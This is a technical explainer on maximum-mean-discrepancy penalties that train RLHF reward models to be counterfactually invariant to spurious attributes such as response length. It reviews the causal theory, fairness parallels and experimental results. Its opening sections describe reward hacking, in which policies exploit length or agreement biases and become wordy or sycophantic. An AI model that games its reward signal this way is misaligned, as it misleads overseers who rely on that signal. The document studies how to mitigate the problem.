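# Maximum-mean-discrepancy penalties for counterfactually invariant reward models

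## What the penalty is meant to fix

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train the reward model to predict which responses people prefer, then train a language model, the policy, to earn high scores from it. Errors in the scores carry over to the policy. If the reward model gives extra points for length or for agreement with the user, the policy turns wordy or sycophantic. One remedy is a maximum-mean-discrepancy penalty, a term added to the reward model's training objective that grows as the distribution of scores differs more between groups of responses, such as short and long ones. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is a distance between two probability distributions that can be estimated from samples.

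### From preference pairs to a policy

The training data consist of preference pairs. Each pair has one prompt $x$ and two responses, of which a labeller has picked one: the chosen response $y^+$, as against the rejected response $y^-$. The usual way to connect such choices with scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

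Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of winning. A lead of one point gives about 73%, a lead of two points about 88%. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, which means minimising the Bradley-Terry loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)\big]$$

The loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores. Adding a constant to every score under one prompt (a prompt offset) leaves the loss unchanged, so preference data never fix the absolute level of a score. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) states this as an identification result, in which the data determine score differences between responses to the same prompt but leave the scores free up to an arbitrary function of the prompt. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir,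 Shen and colleagues, 2026) concludes that, in practice, scores under different prompts need not share a scale. This is harmless unless scores are compared across prompts, as they are in an MMD penalty.

In the second stage the policy $\pi_\theta$ generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the policy to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

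Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model from which training started. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) term is zero when the policy gives every response the same probability as that model, and it rises as the policy moves away. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the term's weight. The term limits how far the policy moves but not in which direction, so if long responses score higher, the policy can still increase its reward by writing more.

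### How length gets into the score

MultiPref is a dataset of preference judgments. In 58.7% of its judgments one response has at least one and a half times as many words as the other, and the longer response wins 73% of those, according to *BA-DPO* (2026), which proposes a bias correction for preference training. As an illustration, take a reward model so crude that it can register only one thing, whether a response is markedly longer than its partner, and suppose it gives such a response a bonus of $b$ points. Its average loss on these pairs is

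$$-0.73 \log \sigma(b) - 0.27 \log \sigma(-b)$$

With no bonus the loss is 0.693. It reaches its minimum, 0.583, at $b = \log(0.73/0.27) \approx 0.99$, so training will produce a bonus of about one point for length. More pairs from the same source do not remove this bonus. If the pairs are independent, the standard error of $b$ is about 0.23 with a hundred pairs and about 0.02 with ten thousand, but the estimate centres on 0.99 in both cases.

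Real reward models read the whole text, so in principle they could separate quality from length. Whether more data would help them do so depends on where the correlation comes from. It may come from the labels themselves, because people reward padding or flattery. In that case, a cue such as length predicts the chosen response in the data distribution, as *Patterning in Practice* (2026) notes of the surface cues in its training set, and a model that ignored the cue would have a higher loss. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which brought the MMD penalty to reward models, is referring to this kind of error when it calls spurious correlations irreducible. It adds that a larger dataset may even make the resulting exploitation worse.

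The other possibility is that the labels are sound and good answers tend to be long. In that case, "irreducible" is too strong. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar simulated this using the truthfulness and instruction-following ratings in UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. They generated labels from a fixed weighting of the two ratings, trained reward models on samples in which the two were more or less correlated, and tested on pairs where the correlation ran the other way. Accuracy on those pairs fell from 64.5% with uncorrelated training data to 57.8% at a correlation of 0.9, while accuracy on pairs like the training pairs hardly changed (69.3% against 67.6%). They stress that the difficulty is statistical, since a model could tell the two features apart given unlimited data that included every combination of them. But some combinations are rare, and they give the example of answers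 that are both complete and succinct. In the generated outputs of *JudgmentBench* (2026), which compares two ways of having people assess quality, the longer output was also the one built to be better in 99.3% of comparisons, so nobody could learn much from them about length apart from quality.

A small length bias in preference data can become a large one in a reward model's scores. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied three preference datasets in which always choosing the longer response matches the label 55.7%, 59.6% and 63.1% of the time. When they scored sets of eight responses to the same prompt, the average correlations between length and score were 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67, respectively. The strongest correlation came from the dataset with the weakest length bias, the question-answering set WebGPT. They suggest that reward models learn little from most pairs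 and much more from a minority of easy ones, in which the longer response is preferred. PPO on the WebGPT reward model increased the average response length from 100 tokens to 230, and only 2% of the gain in score remained when they compared responses of similar length.

Those reward models date from 2023, and length affects some newer ones differently. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, pairing an incorrect answer with a correct one that was either concise (171 words on average) or verbose (477 words). Length had a significant effect on all five. The oldest scored the verbose version higher, while several newer ones, whose developers had curated the data against verbosity, scored it lower, sometimes so much lower that a concise wrong answer beat a verbose right one.

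### What makes an attribute spurious

A spurious attribute, written $Z$, is a property that the designer has decided should not affect the score, such as length, agreement or the mention of a demographic group. That decision comes from outside the data. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, informally define a spurious correlation as dependence on something "that an analyst thinks shouldn't matter", and they leave each analyst to judge which dependencies count. Wang and colleagues likewise concede in a footnote that by "true" causality they mean what the user believes to be true. It is hard to see how the data could settle the question, because a labeller who likes padding and one who likes the extra information in longer answers can make the same choices.

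For length, the judgement is contestable. Singhal and colleagues allow that optimising for length may be legitimate, since longer answers can be more informative. The judgement may also vary by prompt, because a summary and a short story have different ideal lengths. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites work by Bu and colleagues in which two length corrections lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer response.

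Demographic attributes raise the same problem, since a patient's sex is irrelevant to some medical questions and decisive for others. Demir and colleagues drew up a labelling policy with domain experts and used it to label some 2,500 pairs of prompts individually by whether the demographic detail changes what a correct answer must contain. A designer who declares $Z$ spurious for a whole dataset skips that work but accepts the error on prompts where $Z$ did matter. For length, Fein and colleagues use a narrower condition, requiring only that it make no difference when the correctness of the answer is held fixed.

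### Counterfactual invariance

The requirement that $Z$ should not matter needs a definition that one can work with. Write $T$ for the prompt together with its response, and $T(z)$ for what that pair would have been had the spurious attribute taken the value $z$ and everything else stayed as it was. A reward model is counterfactually invariant to $Z$ if

$$r(T(z)) = r(T(z')) \quad \text{for all } z, z'$$

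Veitch and colleagues introduced the definition for classifiers, and Wang and colleagues carry it over to rewards unchanged.

Suppose a user asks why their bread did not rise, and a 100-word answer attributes the problem to dead yeast, explains how to test a new packet in warm water, and warns against water that is too hot. If the reward model gives this answer 1.4, invariance to length means that a 50-word version with the same diagnosis, test, warning and tone also gets 1.4. A long answer that identifies the cause may still outscore a short one that misses it, because those two differ in more than length. Invariance rules out lower scores for length as well as higher ones, so the newer reward models that mark down verbosity and the older ones that favour it both violate the condition.

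### Why pairs that differ only in $Z$ are hard to get

The direct way to enforce the definition would be to build such pairs and penalise any difference in their scores. This would require the second text of each pair but no new preference labels. It is practical for some attributes. Demir and colleagues use fixed rules that swap demographic words and repair the grammar, turning a sentence about a female patient who can call tomorrow into the same sentence about a male patient. Similar rules could delete a stock opening phrase of agreement.

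Length is hard to change on its own. To cut the bread answer to 50 words, an editor could drop the yeast test, which makes it less complete, drop the warning about hot water, which makes it less cautious, or keep everything in clipped fragments, which makes it less readable. The condition that everything else stays the same doesn't determine which of these versions is the right one. Wang and colleagues avoid counterfactual examples for this reason, noting that it is very hard to turn a response of length 100 into its counterpart of length 50.

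Language models can write the second version, but they also change other things. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a film review full of typing errors, which a reward model scored at −7.6. When GPT-4o rewrote the review so that it no longer began with a vowel, the score rose to −5.6, and it stayed there when a second rewrite put the vowel back. The score had risen because GPT-4o also corrected the spelling, and the first letter had no effect. *RATE* therefore compares the first rewrite with the second, so that the corrections cancel. The paper proves that this gives the right average effect if the unwanted changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite and if their effect on the score simply adds to the attribute's effect. The first assumption is easier to accept for spelling than for length, since shortening tends to lose material and lengthening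 tends to add it.

Other attempts have the same problem. *JudgmentBench* reversed which of two outputs was longer by generating new outputs to a word-count target, and acknowledges that this may also have changed their quality. *DynaCF* (2026) measures how far a reward model's preferences shift under surface edits, using variants of the chosen response with the formatting, verbosity or tone neutralised. When it finds no valid variant, it sets the sensitivity to zero, which treats the pair as unaffected.

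Imperfect rewrites also make it hard to tell how large the length bias is. Comparing the average scores of long and short responses mixes the effect of length with the effects of everything that accompanies it. Using their double rewrites, Reber and colleagues found much smaller length effects in several leading reward models of the time, and they suggest that length bias may be mainly an artefact of naive evaluation. Fein and colleagues later found a length bias even with the question and the correctness of the answer held fixed, which is evidence against applying that suggestion too broadly. But their verbose answers were single rewrites by a language model, so some of the measured effect could come from changes other than length.

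### The indirect route

The MMD penalty does not need the second text. It uses a statistical independence that every counterfactually invariant reward must satisfy, given some assumptions about how the data arose. In the simplest case, the score is independent of $Z$. The penalty measures how far the current reward model violates that independence on ordinary data by comparing the distribution of its scores across values of $Z$. This requires only a recorded value of $Z$ for each response, such as a word count when $Z$ is length. The training objective adds the measured violation, multiplied by a penalty weight $\lambda$, to the Bradley-Terry loss, so training trades one off against the other.

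Veitch and colleagues, at Google Research and the University of Chicago, proposed this in 2021 for text classifiers, such as those that predict whether readers will find a product review helpful. Wang and colleagues, at Meta and the University of Chicago, adapted it to reward models in January 2025, calling the result a causal reward model (CRM). Both papers state that the independence is necessary but not sufficient for invariance. Invariance is defined by comparing each response with its unseen counterpart, whereas the penalty compares groups of different responses. A reward model can therefore treat two groups alike overall and still score individual answers by their length. Veitch and colleagues regard this gap as a fundamental limit of working from observed data.

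## Which independence an invariant classifier must satisfy

An invariant score is independent of $Z$ only in data that arose in certain ways. In other data, its distribution will differ between groups, and penalizing that difference works against invariance. Veitch and colleagues worked out which independence condition an invariant text classifier should satisfy, where the classifier is a function $f$ that predicts a label $Y$ from a text $X$. The condition depends on whether the text causes the label or the label causes the text, and on why the label and $Z$ are correlated.

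### Splitting the text into parts

A review's topic, tone and writing quality may all bear on its label, and a causal graph with every such property in it would be unmanageable. Veitch and colleagues therefore sort the content of a text only by how it relates to $Y$ and $Z$. In one of their examples the classifier predicts whether readers will vote a product review helpful ($Y$), and its designer does not want the review's sentiment ($Z$) to matter. Changing "Great shoes!" to "Bad shoes!" should leave the prediction alone. The text then has three parts:

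- $X_Z^{\perp}$ is the part that $Z$ does not influence. The topic of the review belongs here if reviewers choose it regardless of their sentiment.
- $X_Y^{\perp}$ is the part with no causal link to $Y$, though $Z$ may influence it. Words that merely express approval would belong here.
- $X_{Y\wedge Z}$ is the part that $Z$ influences and that also has a causal link to $Y$. An enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer, more detailed review, and readers may find the detail helpful.

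$X_Z^{\perp}$ is all the information in the text that would have been the same under every value of $Z$. Like the other parts, it need not be a distinct passage. Veitch and colleagues prove that it is well defined whenever $Z$ is discrete. A classifier is counterfactually invariant exactly when its output depends only on $X_Z^{\perp}$. So if $X_Z^{\perp}$ is independent of $Z$ in the data, the output of every invariant classifier is also independent of $Z$, and the problem reduces to finding how $X_Z^{\perp}$ and $Z$ are related.

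### Where the correlation comes from

In the helpfulness example, the text causes the label because readers vote on a review after reading it. Other labels come before the text. For example, a film critic who has decided on two stars writes a review to match, so a classifier that predicts the star rating from the review works in what Veitch and colleagues call the anti-causal direction. In their example, $Z$ is the film's genre, and the prediction should not change when "Hugh Grant" replaces "Adam Sandler".

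The causal direction is not always clear. Eisenstein, one of the four co-authors, points out in *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) that many labelling tasks fit either description. The writer may have had the label in mind, or an annotator may have chosen the label from the text alone.

$Z$ and $Y$ can also be correlated for reasons outside the text. One is confounding, where the two share a cause. People who review books may be more upbeat than people who review clothing, and book buyers may also be quicker to click "helpful", so positive sentiment would be correlated with helpfulness. The other is selection, where $Y$ and $Z$ affect which texts enter the dataset. A dataset might include only films with at least 100 reviews. If most romantic comedies get that many but only excellent horror films do, horror will be correlated with high ratings in the dataset even if it isn't among films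 in general.

Veitch and colleagues call the association between $Y$ and $Z$ purely spurious if $Y \perp X \mid X_Z^{\perp}, Z$, meaning that the rest of the text carries no further information about the label $Y$ once $X_Z^{\perp}$ and $Z$ are known. The helpfulness example fails this condition if enthusiasm leads to detail and detail earns votes.

### The theorem and the reasons for it

Their Theorem 3.2 gives the independence that every counterfactually invariant classifier satisfies:

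| How the data arose | Implied independence |
|---|---|
| The label causes the text | $f(X) \perp Z \mid Y$ |
| The text causes the label, with no selection (confounding allowed) | $f(X) \perp Z$ |
| The text causes the label, with selection but no confounding, and the association is purely spurious | $f(X) \perp Z \mid Y$ |

When the label causes the text, $X_Z^{\perp}$ and $Z$ are related only through the label. Reviews of comedies may contain more praise than reviews of horror films because the comedies in the sample have higher ratings. Among reviews with the same rating, $X_Z^{\perp}$ and genre are independent, whether confounding or selection created the overall association. For example, an invariant classifier might give positive reviews an average score of 0.9 and negative ones 0.2, whatever the genre. If 70% of comedy reviews but only 40% of horror reviews are positive, the average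 score is 0.69 for comedy and 0.48 for horror. Marginal matching would penalise this 0.21 difference, even though no review's score depends on its genre.

When the text causes the label and there is no selection, $X_Z^{\perp}$ and $Z$ are each related to $Y$ but are independent of each other over the whole dataset, so any score that uses only $X_Z^{\perp}$ is also independent of $Z$. Conditioning on the label breaks this independence. Among reviews that readers found helpful, one on a dull topic must have had something else in its favour, such as the detail an enthusiast adds. Dull topics and enthusiasm are therefore correlated within the helpful reviews, although they are unrelated overall, and label-conditional matching would penalise an invariant classifier for that correlation.

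Selection reverses the advice, so an invariant classifier's scores should match across sentiment within each label rather than overall. Suppose half of all reviews are clearly written, readers find 80% of the clear ones and 20% of the others helpful, and sentiment is positive or negative with equal probability, independent of clarity and votes. The site then deletes three quarters of the reviews that are both negative and unhelpful. Clear reviews make up 50% of the positive reviews and 68% of the remaining negative ones. A classifier that scores only clarity is invariant to sentiment, but it now gives negative reviews higher scores on average. Its scores still match within each label, because 80% of helpful reviews and 20% of unhelpful ones are clear for either sentiment. The two extra conditions rule out a shared cause of $Y$ and $Z$ and any influence on votes from the detail that enthusiasm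 brings, since either would link $X_Z^{\perp}$ and $Z$ again after conditioning on the label.

This all assumes that $X_Z^{\perp}$ and $Z$ have no common cause of their own. Veitch and colleagues call this the paper's main limitation and say that their procedure discards more information than necessary when the assumption fails. The assumption is doubtful when $Z$ is length, because a hard question can require both better reasoning and more words.

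In *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, Fawkes and Evans (2023) derive the same independences from a more general rule. If $f$ is invariant, then $f(X) \perp Z \mid S$ for every valid adjustment set $S$, meaning any set of variables that is sufficient to adjust for when estimating the effect of $Z$ on $f(X)$. The rule also applies to graphs that Veitch and colleagues did not consider, and it does not require $Z$ to be discrete.

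### Two penalties

With a binary label and a binary attribute, each independence becomes a penalty that is zero when the independence holds:

$$\text{marginal} = \mathrm{MMD}\big(P(f(X)\mid Z=0),\; P(f(X)\mid Z=1)\big)$$

$$\text{label-conditional} = \sum_{y\in\{0,1\}} \mathrm{MMD}\big(P(f(X)\mid Z=0, Y=y),\; P(f(X)\mid Z=1, Y=y)\big)$$

Each training step estimates the chosen penalty on a minibatch, a small sample of the data. The theory does not require MMD. Veitch and colleagues mention adversarial methods as an alternative, and *DISCO* (2025) uses distance correlation to enforce the label-conditional independence.

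The label-conditional penalty is harder to estimate than the marginal one. Pogodin, Deka and colleagues (2022) note in *Efficient Conditionally Invariant Representation Learning* that conditioning on $Y$ splits the data, and that a minibatch often has too few examples for a reliable estimate. In a batch of 64 with all combinations equally common, the marginal penalty compares 32 scores with 32, while the label-conditional penalty makes two comparisons of 16 with 16. The problem grows with the number of label values. When labels are continuous, the split leaves almost nothing to compare, and Pogodin and colleagues developed their method for this case.

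A designer cannot avoid the choice by imposing both. If $f(X) \perp Z \mid Y$, the distribution of scores in a group is a mixture of the distributions for the two labels:

$$P(f(X)\mid Z=z) = \sum_{y} P(f(X)\mid Y=y)\,P(Y=y\mid Z=z)$$

The mixture is the same for both values of $Z$ only if the labels are equally common in both groups, or if the classifier's scores have the same distribution for both labels, in which case the classifier is useless. For the label-conditional version, *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), a software library for classifiers whose training data come from several sources, averages over $Z$ and finds that the distribution of predictions depends only on $P(f(X)\mid Y)$ and the label frequencies. The association between label and source can then change without affecting the classifier's performance, which is part of this version's appeal.

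### The same conditions in the fairness literature

Researchers on algorithmic fairness had already formulated all three conditions. Counterfactual invariance is counterfactual fairness with $Z$ as the protected attribute. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus et al., 2017) defines a decision as fair towards an individual if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different demographic group. The marginal condition $f(X) \perp Z$ is demographic parity, which for a yes-or-no decision means equal rates of "yes" in every group. The label-conditional one is equalized odds, which allows the rates to differ overall but requires them to be equal among people with the same true outcome.

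Fairness researchers have long known that these criteria conflict. Theorem 3.2 offers a way to choose between them, because counterfactual fairness implies one or the other depending on how the data were generated. Veitch and colleagues suggest that one might treat counterfactual fairness as the fundamental notion, but they leave open whether that is ethically sound.

*Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (Anthis and Veitch, 2023) extends the analysis to selection on the predictors, as when a bank has repayment records only for people whose finances and demographic group led them to become its customers. The matching criterion is then calibration, $Y \perp Z \mid f(X)$, rather than demographic parity or equalized odds. Calibration requires that people with the same prediction have the same chance of the outcome in every group. In a simulation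 on census income data with this kind of selection, the paper's counterfactually fair predictor had a calibration gap of only 0.004 between groups, but gaps of 0.143 in demographic parity and 0.079 in equalized odds. Either MMD penalty would have pushed this predictor to change, even though it was already counterfactually fair.

### Experiments with BERT

Veitch and colleagues tested the penalties in 2021 on classifiers built from BERT, a language model far smaller than today's. They trained many copies on each dataset, each with one of the two penalties and a penalty weight between 0 and 128. Both penalties used a Gaussian kernel.

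The cleanest test used a synthetic attribute $Z$, assigned by coin flip to 100,000 Amazon reviews of clothing, shoes and jewellery, each cut to its first twenty tokens. In half the reviews, "the" and "and" became "thexxxxx" and "andxxxxx"; in the other half, the suffix was "yyyyy". The label $Y$ was whether the review gave four or five stars. Resampling the data so that $Y$ and $Z$ agreed only 30% of the time left 13,315 training examples in which the suffix helped predict the label. Reviewers write their text to explain their rating, so label-conditional matching is the right choice under the theory.

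Swapping the suffixes gives the exact counterfactual of every review, so invariance can be measured directly here. With label-conditional matching, the swap changed the predicted label in as few as 1.4% of reviews, with little loss of accuracy. The best result for marginal matching was 2.8%, and strong marginal penalties also made the predictions stable but led to very low accuracy. This is good evidence that the penalty can produce invariance in individual texts, but the case is an easy one, because the attribute changed only the spelling of two words and left nearly everything else in $X_Z^{\perp}$.

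They then used natural sentiment as $Z$, with the star rating as a proxy, and built one dataset for each causal direction. In the causal dataset, the label was whether a review had many helpful votes. They set the threshold for "many" separately for positive and negative reviews to control the confounding. In the other dataset, the label was whether the product had the category tag "Clothing". This direction is anti-causal because the product determines what the reviewer writes about. They created the association in this dataset by selecting a subset. They also swapped positive and negative adjectives to produce rough counterfactuals.

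On both datasets, the penalty that matched the causal structure made predictions less sensitive to the swaps. On the anti-causal data, marginal matching made them more sensitive than they were with no penalty. The choice of penalty also mattered when the correlation between label and sentiment changed. The two agreed 30% of the time in training, and on a test set where they agreed 80% of the time, the unpenalised helpfulness classifier did worse than chance. Classifiers trained with the penalty that matched the causal structure did better there, but were somewhat less accurate on data like the training data because they no longer used the correlation.

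The remaining dataset, MNLI, has a naturally occurring flaw. Each example is a pair of sentences, and the label records whether the second contradicts the first, follows from it or does neither. Annotators wrote the second sentence to fit a given label, and they often produced contradictions by adding a word such as "not". Veitch and colleagues took the presence of a negation word as $Z$ and measured accuracy in the worst of the groups formed by label and negation. Label-conditional matching greatly improved this accuracy with only a small loss in overall accuracy, while marginal matching did not improve on the baseline. When the penalty weight was too large, the model gave every pair the same label, which satisfies any independence condition but gives zero accuracy in the worst group.

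These experiments support matching the penalty to the causal structure, at least for binary attributes and labels with a fairly clear causal direction. Preference labels compare two texts, so placing them in either graph requires a further argument.

### Independence without invariance

Veitch and colleagues give a second reason, besides the difference between individual texts and groups, why the independence does not guarantee invariance. $Z$ can influence the output even when $Z$ and the output are independent in the data, for instance if some values of $Z$ never occur in training or if the graph omits a common cause of $Z$ and the text.

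Fawkes and Evans prove that no set of independences puts any bound on the share of texts whose output would stay the same if $Z$ changed. Suppose a classifier outputs high or low, $Z$ is whether a text is short or long, and half the texts at each length score high, so that score and length are independent. The classifier is invariant if, at each length, half the texts would score high whether short or long and the other half would score low either way. But the data would look the same if, at each length, half the texts would score high only if long and the other half only if short, in which case changing the length would reverse every prediction.

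Other features of the data can bound the share of texts whose scores length does not affect. If a fraction $p$ of each group gets a low score, this share is $1 - 2p + 2\lambda$, where $\lambda$, the fraction of texts that would score low at both lengths, is unobservable but lies between $\max(0, 2p-1)$ and $p$. The share can be anywhere from 0 to 1 at $p = 0.5$, but only from 0.8 to 1 at $p = 0.1$, because there are too few low scores for many texts to switch. Continuous scores give no such bound, since two groups can have identical distributions even if every text would get a different score at the other length.

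The same thing can happen in ordinary language. Eisenstein describes a toy set of restaurant reviews in which negation is equally common in positive and negative reviews, so "was delicious" and "was not disappointing" both occur, as do their opposites. The word "not" alone then carries no information about sentiment. A classifier that labels every review correctly would have a marginal penalty of zero for negation, even though adding or removing "not" would reverse each of its predictions. That dependence on negation is correct, but the penalty would also fail to detect a harmful dependence of the same form.

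Silva (2024) gives a version with continuous scores in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, a reply to a published claim that the two criteria are equivalent. Each person has a measurement whose distribution depends on their group, and their score is the number of standard deviations by which that measurement exceeds their group's average. The scores have the same distribution in both groups by construction. Whether a person would keep their score in the other group depends on the correlation between their actual measurement and the one they would have had there. The score is invariant if the correlation is perfect, but if it is zero, the person's score in the other group is unrelated to their actual one. No experiment can determine this correlation, because nobody is observed in both groups.

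Anthis and Veitch, however, prove that in suitable graphs a predictor is counterfactually fair if and only if it meets the matching group criterion. Their proof assumes faithfulness, meaning that independences in the data come from the structure of the graph and never from effects that happen to cancel out. This assumption is plausible for a predictor not tuned towards independence. It is much less plausible for one trained with an MMD penalty, because training favours any weights that lower the penalty, including weights under which a direct effect of $Z$ offsets an indirect one. The equivalence is therefore better suited to auditing a finished model than to justifying the penalty.

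Fawkes and Evans also show that, for almost all causal models with discrete variables, a classifier is invariant only if it uses no input that $Z$ influences. If $Z$ influences every input, an invariant classifier must be constant. However, "almost all" refers to models drawn at random from the space of possible models, and texts are not generated that way. The suffix experiment is an exception by design, because $Z$ altered the text but an invariant classifier could still use all the other words. For length, it is less clear how much of a response such a classifier could use.

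Fawkes and Evans show that, given a valid adjustment set, the independence is equivalent to a distributional form of invariance, in which changing $Z$ for everyone would not change the distribution of scores. Individual scores could still rise or fall, as long as the overall distribution stayed the same.

### When the invariant classifier is not the best one

Invariance also helps when the data distribution shifts. Veitch and colleagues prove, under conditions close to those of Theorem 3.2, that the invariant classifier with the lowest expected loss on the training distribution also has the lowest of any invariant classifier on certain shifted distributions. These distributions share the training distribution's causal graph and label frequencies but differ in the non-causal association between $Y$ and $Z$. With confounding in the causal direction, the proof also requires the confounder's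 effect on the label to be additive. Makar and D'Amour (2022), in *Fairness and robustness in anti-causal prediction*, found that when the label causes the features, a classifier that satisfies equalized odds has the same expected loss across such shifts.

But the best invariant classifier need not be the best classifier in the worst case over all these distributions (Theorem 4.4). A classifier that is not invariant can do better because it can use $X_{Y\wedge Z}$, which an invariant classifier must ignore even if it is informative in every distribution. In the paper's example, $Y$ and $Z$ are binary and the text is a single bit that is 1 only when both are 1. $Z$ influences that bit, so an invariant classifier can only output a constant. Yet whenever the bit is 1, the label is also 1, in any distribution. If $Y$ and $Z$ are independent fair coins, using the bit raises accuracy from 50% to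 75% and lowers the cross-entropy loss from 0.69 to 0.48.

The two classifiers coincide if the association is purely spurious and no value of $Z$ fully determines the label. In that case, a classifier loses whatever it gained from $Z$ under a positive correlation when the correlation turns negative.

Negation in MNLI does not fit this condition. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) distinguishes features that are irrelevant to a label, such as a director's name in a film review, from features that are necessary but not sufficient. "The differential will not grow" contradicts a sentence about the differential compounding over time, but removing "not" removes the contradiction. A model should not infer a contradiction from negation alone, but it cannot do the task if it ignores negation. Joshi and colleagues found that removing such features from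 a model's internal representation significantly reduced its performance. Veitch and colleagues report improved accuracy across groups on MNLI, which probably reflects less reliance on "not" as a shortcut, since a model truly invariant to negation would get many of these pairs wrong.

Length may be more like negation than like a director's name. If writers with more room include more information, some of that information belongs to $X_{Y\wedge Z}$. For example, if writers warn about hot water only when they have words to spare, the warning in the answer about the bread that did not rise would be part of $X_{Y\wedge Z}$, and a reward model invariant to length in this sense could not reward it.

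## Marginal or label-conditional matching for preference pairs

Theorem 3.2 assumes a label that describes one text, such as a review's star rating. In preference data the label is "chosen" or "rejected", which describes a response relative to its partner. A middling answer is chosen over a poor one and rejected in favour of an excellent one, so the same text can appear in both groups. Wang and colleagues test marginal and label-conditional versions of their penalty, which they call unconditional and conditional, but derive only the marginal one. The right choice depends on why the attribute and the label are correlated, and the wrong one can penalise a reward model that tracks quality perfectly.

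### What the label leaves open

The label is even less informative across prompts. Suppose two answers to the question about bread deserve a 3 and a 2 on a common quality scale, while two answers to a tax question deserve a 7 and a 5. The rejected tax answer is then better than the chosen bread answer.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, study how well reward models pick good responses from a pool that spans many prompts. In HelpSteer, one of their datasets, annotators rate the helpfulness of each response separately from 0 to 4. About 26% of the variation in those ratings lies between prompts, although the share is close to zero in its successor, HelpSteer2. They also trained pairs of small reward models on HelpSteer that differed only in whether the training loss included each prompt's average rating. At the larger model size, the model trained without the averages was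 slightly better at ranking responses to the same prompt (76.1% against 75.3%). But when each model selected its top 30% of responses from all prompts, the responses selected by the model trained without the averages had ratings 0.118 points lower. Comparisons within prompts evidently leave out information about absolute quality that matters when comparing responses to different prompts.

The chosen group contains both good and bad responses, so grouping responses by "chosen" and "rejected" does not hold quality fixed the way grouping reviews by star rating roughly does. If the mix of good and bad differs between long and short chosen responses, a reward model that ignores length will still score the long and short ones differently.

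### Wang and colleagues' graph

In Wang and colleagues' causal graph, the prompt and response $T$ determine a true reward $R$, which in turn determines the preference label $L$ through the Bradley-Terry model. The spurious attribute $Z$ influences part of $T$. It also has a direct arrow to $L$, which represents biased labelling. A labeller who finds two answers equally good may pick the longer one because it looks more thorough. One way to write this down is to let the labeller's choice depend on

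$$R_1 - R_2 + \gamma\,(Z_1 - Z_2)$$

where $\gamma$ is the strength of the bias.

The text splits into the same parts as in the theory for classifiers, now written $T^{Z,\perp}$ (not influenced by $Z$), $T^{L,\perp}$ (no effect on the label) and $T^{Z\wedge L}$ (linked to both). The derivation of the marginal condition then takes three steps:

1. A counterfactually invariant reward depends only on $T^{Z,\perp}$.
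2. Every route in the graph between $T^{Z,\perp}$ and $Z$ passes through a common effect. One route is $T^{Z,\perp} \to R \to L \leftarrow Z$, and the other is $T^{Z,\perp} \to R \leftarrow T^{Z\wedge L} \leftarrow Z$. Two causes of a common effect remain independent as long as nobody sorts or filters the data by that effect or its consequences, so $T^{Z,\perp} \perp Z$.
3. Any function of $T^{Z,\perp}$ is then also independent of $Z$, so $r(T) \perp Z$.

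For the second step, Wang and colleagues' text says that $T^{L,\perp}$ is the component independent of $Z$, but their figure caption names $T^{Z,\perp}$, and the caption must be right. $Z$ can influence $T^{L,\perp}$. For example, padding that no labeller cares about would belong to $T^{L,\perp}$, and the amount of padding varies with length. Even if $T^{L,\perp}$ were independent of $Z$, we could not infer anything from that independence about a reward that depends on $T^{Z,\perp}$. The same passage of the text uses $T^{Z,\perp}$ for the "complementary remaining part", so they most likely mixed up the superscripts, which does not affect the conclusion.

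Wang and colleagues' graph contains only one response, although the label depends on two. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar draw a fuller graph, in which the prompt influences both responses and each response's reward influences the label. Adding the second response to the first graph gives $L$ more causes, but $L$ remains a common effect, so the derivation still holds. Adding the prompt is more of a problem, because a prompt can influence both the length of a response and everything else in it.

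Fairness research has a close parallel to the direct arrow. Anthis and Veitch consider a model trained on records of prosecuted crimes to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. In their example, race affects whether the police report a crime but not whether the person commits one, so the bias enters through the recorded label. They prove that under this graph a predictor is counterfactually fair if and only if it meets demographic parity, the marginal condition. In their simulation of such measurement error, the counterfactually fair predictor had a gap of 0.0005 in demographic parity but 0.091 in equalized odds, the label-conditional condition.

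Wang and colleagues introduce their label-conditional version only in their experiments. They split the data into chosen and rejected responses and apply the penalty within each subset because, they say, the focus in practice is typically on the model's ability to generate the chosen responses. That is a reason to care more about the chosen responses, but it has no bearing on whether an invariant reward has the same distribution for long and short chosen responses. Under their own graph it generally does not, because the label $L$ is a common effect of quality and length, and grouping by $L$ creates a correlation between them.

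### When labellers favour length

A small example shows how this correlation arises. Let quality $q$ and length $z$ each be $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, independently of each other, and suppose for now that labellers compare each response with a fixed standard. They choose it if it is good or long, and reject it otherwise. In the chosen group, all the short responses are good, but only half the long ones are.

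The ideal reward here is $r = q$. Over all responses, it has the same distribution for long and short ones, with an average of 0, so the marginal penalty is zero. Within the chosen group, its average is $+1$ for short responses and 0 for long ones, and the label-conditional penalty penalises this difference as a bias against length. Suppose the reward has the form $q + bz$ and training equalises only the averages. Equal averages require $1 - b = b$, so $b = 0.5$, and the penalty would add a bonus for length to a reward that had none.

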